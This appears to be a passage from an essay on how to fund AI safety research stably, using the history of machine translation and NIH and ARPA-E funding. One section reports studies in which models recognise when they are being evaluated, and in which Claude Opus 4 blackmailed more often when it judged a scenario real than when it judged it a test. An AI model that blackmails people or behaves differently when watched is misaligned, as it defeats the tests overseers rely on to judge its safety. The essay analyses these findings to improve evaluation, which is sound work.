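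One reply is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Anthropic made this argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* in 2023, and it had an obvious interest in doing so because it sells such models. OpenAI argued the same year that a delay could make later progress more sudden, because computing power would build up in the meantime. Supporters of a ban can answer that OpenAI's argument applies more to a short pause than to a lasting one that also limits computing power.

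A stock market crash would be a poor substitute for either. It would not make anyone agree to stop, and whoever bought the data centres cheaply could carry on. It would also hurt safety research, which depends on donors and companies with money in AI.

Senator thinks that a boom can end in disillusionment, in a gradual return to realism, or in what he calls "explosion", when the technology does transform the world. He hopes for gradual realism, but he isn't seeking a slowdown for safety's sake. He also warns that companies racing one another could cause a disaster, after which governments would impose clumsy rules and research funding would dry up. Safety research may well keep its funding, though, because a disaster would give governments a strong reason to pay for it.

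The size of safety research and its share of AI research can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that money for AI in general halves and money for safety falls by a quarter. Safety's share would rise by half (0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5), which might please someone worried about a race between the two. But safety research would have lost a quarter of its money and some of its trained people, and that kind of loss is the main danger seen in MT's history.

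### Can safety tests mislead as BLEU did?

A safety test that counts only how often a model refuses dangerous requests can reward the wrong thing, as BLEU did, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. BLEU penalizes short translations for much the same reason. The matching fix for a refusal test is to include harmless requests and count refusals of them as errors.

Goodhart's law applies to safety tests too, if developers train on them. Keeping the questions private, as Scale AI does with DualChem, makes it harder to train on them, but also harder for outsiders to check their quality. Saphra and colleagues point out that testing also gets harder as systems improve, because the remaining mistakes are subtle and turn up in unusual cases.

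Safety tests have a further problem that BLEU never had. AI models can often tell when they are being tested, whereas a translation program in 2005 could not tell a test sentence from a real one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at this.

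This matters only if models behave differently when they detect a test, and Anthropic's blackmail study provides some evidence that they do. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test or real. It blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in about 7 percent of those where it treated it as a test. The scenario was artificial, and written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model does something. But the gap is large, and a dangerous model that behaved this way would look safe in tests.

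Even an honest test with no such gap can rule out only fairly common failures. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is roughly

3 ÷ n

BLEU averaged over a test set, so a few terrible translations barely changed the score. For some kinds of AI failure, even a few would be unacceptable. After 600 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 200, which would mean 5,000 failures in a million uses.

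Other industries have found ways to show that a system will rarely fail. Lighthill praised an automatic landing system that British regulators had certified only after its makers convinced them that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. To show this through trials alone, the makers would have needed about 30 million landings without a failure. They presumably relied on knowing how each part worked and how often it broke. AI developers can't yet make that kind of argument for a large language model, which is one reason safety researchers want to understand what happens inside the models as well as test their outputs.

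## How can funders change a field's direction without emptying it?

Researchers rarely change subject just because a funder asks, so steering a field costs more than the new research itself. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates this extra cost using records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Scientists propose most of the research the NIH funds, but the agency also holds competitions that each set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as opioid abuse or children's brain tumours.

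Myers, an economist, knew how much each competition offered and which scientists had entered. A program scored how well the topic matched each scientist's earlier papers by comparing the terms used in each, giving rare terms extra weight. From this he worked out how much money made up for a worse match, and estimated that a scientist would want about $4 million to change direction by 30 percent. Changes of that size were common in his data, but none of the NIH's usual grants pays that much.

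Even a small change of direction is expensive. An online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and could next test one against either dengue or the monkey relative of HIV. Myers estimates that the HIV-related project would need to bring four times as much expected grant money (the sum multiplied by the chance of winning it) to be as attractive as the dengue one. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that how well a topic matched a scientist's past work mattered much more than the sum on offer.

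These figures come from American medical scientists, who train for years in one specialty and often need equipment that costs more than $100,000 apiece. AI researchers working on different questions may use the same models and software, so moving between subjects probably costs them less. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted competitions to fill gaps in what they funded. If scientists had neglected some of those topics because they found them dull, his estimate would overstate the cost of moving them to a subject they found interesting. Myers (2020) also found that the competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra money.

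Myers also checked whether the grants changed what people worked on. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers and stayed closer to the topic, but both differences faded after four or five years. A funder that wants a lasting change therefore has to plan for more than one round of grants.

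### Start the new work before ending the old

After the ALPAC report, agencies cut MT funding, but nobody set up the centres for computational linguistics that the committee wanted. Setting up the centres before making the cuts would probably have kept more people in the field. A researcher who loses a grant needs a new job within months, and may have left research by the time a new programme opens. If the new grants come first, the researcher can apply while the old grant still pays their salary. DARPA did roughly this in 2011, when it started BOLT while GALE's budget was shrinking. SRI and BBN, which had both led GALE teams, went on to work on BOLT.

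A funder can move money to a new subject as old grants end, without paying for two full programmes at once. Suppose the old programme costs 10 units a year and consists of four-year grants, a quarter of which end each year. If the funder puts the 2.5 units freed each year into the new subject, all the money will have moved by the fourth year. Total spending never rises above 10 units a year, and nobody loses a grant early.

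It may also help to pay scientists to change subjects. Myers knows of no grant that asks only that scientists change what their laboratory works on, because funders nearly always expect research results in return. A year's salary to learn a new subject would cost far less than $4 million, but nobody seems to have tested whether established scientists would accept it or stay in the new subject afterwards.

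People who haven't yet chosen a specialty have less to give up, which is a good argument for training programmes such as MATS. Newcomers also face barriers other than money. Myers cites research showing that when a prominent scientist dies unexpectedly, people from neighbouring subjects tend to move into the field, perhaps because there is less competition or because a gatekeeper is gone. A funder can get some of the same effect by choosing reviewers from outside the established groups.

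An overlap between old and new funding gives the old programme's supporters time to defend it, even when the work is weak. The European Community gave Eurotra more money twice after a review panel had found serious faults in it. If the funder announces an end date when the new funding opens, everyone knows how long the overlap will last, but researchers will take the date seriously only if the funder has kept to such dates before.

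### Make somebody responsible

The centres John Pierce proposed had a price, but no official was responsible for setting them up. Zbigniew Pankowicz had an Air Force budget, and the MT groups he supported lasted into the 1970s. If a new subject has its own budget, people notice when the money goes unspent, and an official responsible for the subject will argue for it when money is short.

Some agencies modelled on DARPA take this idea much further. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how these agencies hire a specialist for three to five years to design a programme, choose its projects and supervise them closely, with the power to change or end them. At ARPA-E, which funds energy research, designing the programme can take half of a three-year term. A typical programme might give ten teams $3 million each.

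*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) draws on ARPA-E's internal records to examine how its programme directors use this freedom. Outside experts score every proposal, but the directors can ignore the scores. ARPA-E selected 31 percent of the 1,216 proposals in the data, which covered 2009 to 2015. By the end of 2015, 165 projects had finished, at a cost of $393 million. If the agency had simply funded the proposals with the highest average scores, 55 percent of these projects would not have been funded.

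The directors gave some weight to the reviewers' scores. Each extra point on a five-point scale raised a proposal's chances of funding by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if the directors had strictly followed the ranking. They tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer liked very much, even if another disliked them. Three quarters of the finished projects had produced a publication, a patent application or some commercial progress, and the low-scoring projects did about as well as the others.

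This is evidence that the directors' freedom did no obvious harm, but it doesn't show that they picked better research. Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals they turned down would have done, and a few years is too short to judge projects that aim at a breakthrough. But *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (Physics Today, 2020) reports that Goldstein and other colleagues compared 25 of ARPA-E's first start-up companies with 1,262 others and found that the agency had had limited success in moving its technologies towards the market. She and the agency's managers thought ARPA-E was doing its own job and that the companies needed other kinds of help afterwards. The MT groups at Grenoble and Montreal had the same difficulty when they built good systems that had no ready users.

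Most of this evidence also comes from a small group of people. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) concluded that giving directors authority helps to create the conditions for success but does not ensure it. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee that wrote it, and Goldstein and Kearney were the committee's consultants. Kearney also invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology), an official who had spent 11 years at such agencies before helping to start one for health recalls finding out "how little was actually known" about what makes them work.

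Azoulay and colleagues think the approach suits problems with measurable goals. One ARPA-E programme aimed to find ways to store electricity for $100 per kilowatt-hour, a price that later became the industry's benchmark. They think the approach would suit a project to understand the human brain much less well, because nobody can measure progress towards that goal. Some safety research, such as making it harder for users to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, resembles the storage programme. Interpretability is closer to the brain project, although a funder could set targets for particular uses of it, such as detecting a known fault.

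A separate budget is also easier to attack. In the 1960s ARPA paid for much of its AI research out of larger programmes. About a third of the $2.3 million a year that it spent on Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, went to AI, with few specific objectives. The National Research Council explains that after 1969 Lawrence Roberts gave AI a formal programme and its own budget line, which led to more scrutiny and more demands for interim reports and tangible results. Researchers felt constrained. Funding for the main AI centres hardly fell, though, so the greater visibility mostly meant some loss of freedom. Hiding a subject inside a bigger budget works only as long as the official in charge likes it, and a programme that depends on one enthusiast can also lose direction when that person leaves.

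### Raise the money gradually

Grants commit money for years ahead, so an increase in a budget can cause a bust even if nobody ever cuts it.

Suppose each grant costs 1 unit a year for four years, and the funder has 100 units a year to spend. It can start 25 new grants every year, which keeps 100 running at once. Now the budget doubles to 200 and stays there. Grants from the previous three years still take 75, which leaves 125 for new ones. In each of the next three years, only 25 old grants end, so the funder can start only 25 new ones. In the fifth year, all 125 grants from the first year of the increase end together, and the cycle repeats.

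If the budget instead rises by 2.5 units a year for four years, the funder can make 5 new grants each year, half with money freed by grants that have ended and half with new money. It can keep making 5 a year once the budget has reached 20.

| New grants in | Budget doubles at once | Budget rises by 2.5 a year | Budget doubles at once, some grants shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
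| Year 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Year 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Year 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Year 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| *Money spent in years 1–4* | *80* | *65* | *80* |

The last column shows a compromise. In the first year, the funder awards 5 four-year grants, the usual length, and 2.5 grants of each shorter length (one, two and three years), so that they don't all end together. Every later grant lasts four years.

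The sudden increase is hard on applicants. Say 10 people normally compete for 2.5 grants a year, so a quarter of them win. For a quarter to win in the boom year, 50 people must apply, and about 37 of them will lose. If they all try again a year later, when there are only 2.5 grants, about one in fifteen will succeed. Many of these repeat applicants may have entered the field because of the boom.

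Something similar happened to American medical research. The NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, or 66 percent after adjusting for the rising cost of such research. Then Congress and the Bush administration practically froze it. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen calculate in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008) that rising costs had cut the budget's real value by 10.9 percent by 2007. Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH reduced its new awards by 20 percent, but the number of new proposals went up because scientists afraid of losing their laboratories applied more often. By 2007 the winners were submitting about two proposals for every award. The NIH also cut the number of senior scientists running its own laboratories by 9 percent.

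Freeman and Van Reenen think that much of the harm fell on young researchers. Laboratories took on graduate students and junior staff while the money was growing, and they finished their training just as openings became scarce. The doubling of the NIH's budget didn't cause all their troubles, because the average age at which a scientist first won the agency's main type of grant had been rising for decades, from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005.

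The extra money also bought less than its supporters had hoped. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising each year, but not much faster after 1999 than before. Counting papers is a crude way to measure medical research, and Freeman and Van Reenen admit that they can't tell whether a slower increase would have produced more. They rely partly on the general argument that an organisation growing quickly has to hire less suitable people or pay more for the ones it wants, so costs rise faster than the size of the increase. Economists often assume that the cost of adjusting rises with the square of the change. On that assumption, adding 10 units in one year costs 100, while adding 2.5 in each of four years costs 25 in total (4 × 2.5²).

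MT may have gone through a small boom and bust before ALPAC reported. The NSF made large grants in June 1964, and if they covered more than a year, it had less reason to make new ones soon afterwards.

AI safety funding is now growing faster than the NIH's budget did, since Coefficient Giving expected to nearly triple its commitments in 2026. If most of its new grants last two or three years, many will come up for renewal together in 2028 and 2029.

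The case for hurrying is strong if powerful AI is close. In the example, the sudden increase pays for 40 units of research in the first two years and the gradual one pays for 27.5, or 31 percent less. Someone who expects the dangerous period to begin within three years would reasonably worry more about too little research now than about unemployed researchers in 2030. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp increase is sometimes right.

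But spending money quickly doesn't produce experienced researchers quickly. When money moves the same people from one employer to another, as Resolution's did, research grows by less than the budget. Shorter grants for some projects, as in the last column of the table, would allow a fast start without a sharp drop in the second year, but they wouldn't make it easier to find good people in the first.

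A funder can also raise its spending gradually even if the money arrives all at once. In the example, it would have 15 units left over by the end of the third year (7.5 + 5 + 2.5), enough to pay for nine months of research at the new level if its income stopped. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest a version of this for government grants, in which universities receive a little extra with each grant and keep it in a fund that supports researchers when spending levels off.

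### Have several funders, and several users

Having more funders protects a field only if they decide separately, as Systran's did. Eurotra's twelve governments all paid into one plan, so they were in effect a single funder.

If a single funder pays for a whole field and has a one-in-five chance of leaving, the field has a one-in-five chance of losing all its money. If three funders pay a third each, and each independently has the same chance of leaving, the chance of losing everything falls to one in 125 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). The average loss is a fifth of the money in both cases, and with three funders it is more likely that at least one will leave, but a field can usually recover from losing a third of its money. If all three would leave for the same reason, such as a fall in the value of AI companies, the chance of losing everything goes back up to one in five. Safety research already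 has many funders whose wealth depends on AI, so adding another would help less than adding a smaller funder with a different source of income.

Speech recognition is a good example of research supported by several sources. James and Janet Baker left IBM in 1979 because they thought it was too slow to sell simple products. They joined a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up speech recognition less than three years later. They then founded Dragon Systems and funded it through custom projects, early products and government contracts, including one from DARPA in 1991 for translation. According to the National Research Council, Dragon's successful 1997 dictation program grew out of work that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s. DARPA, IBM and Exxon had each at some point stopped funding the Bakers' work or lost them. Other companies that lost sponsors presumably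 closed, and nobody writes their histories, so Dragon's survival may not be typical.

Having several users can also help protect a project's funding. If a company and a government testing centre both rely on a tool for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models, they will have reason to object if its funding ends. Eurotra had no users to defend it in this way.

Having many funders also creates more work for researchers. A researcher with three grants writes three proposals and three sets of reports, and each grant may be too small to hire anyone. Funders may unknowingly pay for the same research twice, or all wait for one another to support something risky. Some duplication is useful, though. DARPA learned a lot by paying three MT teams to take completely different approaches.

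Funders can save everyone time by pooling their money, as sixteen of them did in the British government's Alignment Project, but this replaces many separate decisions with one. When the government's institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, applicants lost access to all the pooled money at once. Funders would avoid both this problem and most of the paperwork if they shared reviewers and application forms but each made their own funding decisions.

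### Say in advance what a review will decide

The NSF had told Congress that it funded language research on its scientific merits, but ALPAC judged MT mainly by whether it would soon save money. Researchers who had taken NSF grants to study language therefore failed to meet a standard the NSF had not set for them. After the quarrel over the tests in its 1970s speech programme, DARPA agreed with its researchers beforehand on test methods and criteria, and Charles Wayne's scored tests later made this routine.

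An agreed measure tells researchers what to aim for and makes it harder for a funder to decide first and look for reasons afterwards. It should come with an agreed consequence, because a review meant to improve a programme can easily become a reason for closing it.

Suppose a funder is paying for ways to find hidden faults in AI models. It could announce that in three years an outside team will take 20 models, toss a coin for each to decide whether to plant a fault in it, and then ask the researchers which models have faults. A team that guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. The funder could promise to renew the grants of teams that score at least 15, and to give the others a year's money to move to another method. ALPAC could have done a similar calculation for its comparison of two translation offices, which used five translations from each, before anyone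 ranked the texts.

The evidence that clear targets help research is fairly thin. ARPA-E reviews its projects every three months, and Azoulay and colleagues report that those that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Overall, though, the agency expanded projects' budgets and timetables more often than it cut them. After 2001, a new DARPA director, Tony Tether, made more use of deadlines that projects had to meet to continue, and the share of the agency's money going to academics fell by half. But he was also moving DARPA towards more immediate military uses, which may explain most of the fall.

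Targets can also become outdated, as ARIA's did when commercial AI improved so quickly. If ARIA had promised to hold its competition whatever happened, it would probably have wasted the money. It is better for a funder to promise a date and a procedure for changing the target, and to publish the reasons for any change, than to promise never to change it. The funder can still cheat, but researchers and journalists can see when it does.

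### Keep some money free of any score

IBM funded its statistical translation method while it was still out of favour. DARPA later tested the method fairly, which would have been impossible if nobody had funded it in the meantime. The tests may also have narrowed the field. The National Research Council says that DARPA's speech evaluations led every team to adopt the most successful techniques quickly, and that this may have reduced the variety of approaches.

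Studies of other sciences support the same conclusion. Goldstein and Kearney cite an experiment in which reviewers systematically marked down the more novel proposals. Azoulay and colleagues describe a comparison of similarly qualified medical scientists, some funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and others by NIH grants with aims fixed in advance. The institute, an American charity, funds "people, not projects" and lets them change direction. Its scientists published more high-impact papers. This is probably the best evidence for leaving good researchers alone. But the charity tries to pick people who are about to do outstanding work, so some of the difference may come from its judgement in choosing them, however carefully economists match the two groups.

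Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, go further and blame citation scoring for a general slowdown in science. They argue that over fifty years, universities and funders came to judge scientists mainly by how often other papers cite them. A new idea attracts few citations while hardly anyone is working on it, so scientists who need citations do better by making small additions to popular subjects. They support this with a simple mathematical model, which shows how the incentive could work but not how much of the slowdown it caused.

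Reviewers' scores can still be useful. Goldstein and Kearney mention a study of nearly thirty years of NIH grants, which found that higher-rated proposals went on to produce more papers and citations. Other researchers used the same data and found that scores could pick out the very best proposals but not rank the rest.

Funding work without scoring it risks favouritism. If no one has to show results, the money may go to friends of the person giving it out, or to famous researchers who have run out of ideas. Funders can limit this by giving each grant a fixed term and changing the person who chooses. They can also limit their losses by keeping unscored work to a small share of the budget. No study has established the right share, and it probably depends on how good the existing tests are. The case for a large share is stronger in safety research than it was in speech recognition, because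 nobody has yet found a measure of progress in safety that is as good as the word error rate.

### What a government, a foundation and a company can each do

Governments can pay for things that no single research group would, such as neutral testing and the shared data of the Linguistic Data Consortium. They can also use the law to create demand for a field's work. If a government required an outside safety check before a company released a powerful model, someone would have to pay for good checks every year, regardless of what donors thought.

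Government agencies are bad at promising steady growth. Congress funds the NIH a year at a time, so the agency's staff could not have decided to spread the doubling of its budget over ten years. ARPA had more freedom in the 1960s, when it could carry uncommitted money into the next year. Members of Congress also regularly ask the NIH for research on particular diseases, and Myers describes how its staff soften the effect. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, the staff asked for work on a Zika vaccine as part of a broader competition on dangerous viruses and bacteria. A government programme on AI safety could use the same method to satisfy a minister worried about the latest incident without moving every researcher onto it.

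Foundations can act faster and plan further ahead than government agencies. They can stagger the end dates of their grants, hold money back for a bad year, and pay for an overlap between old and new work without asking a legislature. They can also make small early grants for unproven ideas. In 1955 Warren Weaver, who had started the interest in MT, received a proposal at the Rockefeller Foundation for a summer meeting on "artificial intelligence". He and a colleague were sceptical, but the colleague suggested changes and the foundation gave $7,500. Companies paid for their own researchers to attend the meeting, which took place at Dartmouth College in 1956 and helped to establish AI as a field. Large government grants followed in the 1960s.

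A foundation's staff answer only to its donors, and no foundation can make a company do anything. A foundation that supplies more than half of a field's money has a duty that smaller ones don't, because its change of mind could cause a bust. If it expects to give less, it could reasonably tell its grantees a year or two beforehand and help them find other funders while it is still paying.

Companies can change their employees' research topics within a week, without needing Myers's $4 million. They can also give outside researchers access to their models and computers. But they can withdraw support just as quickly. IBM helped pay for early AI research, but its interest cooled after an internal report in about 1960 came out strongly against broad support, and OpenAI dropped its superalignment team even faster.

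Outsiders can't do much about a company's plans for its own staff, but they can ask it to put its promises to other people in writing, including how many years the support will last, how much computing power it will provide and how much notice it must give before stopping. A company can also give several years' money up front to a body it doesn't control. The British government chooses the projects that OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project pays for, so OpenAI's executives can't move that money to a product team when their priorities change.
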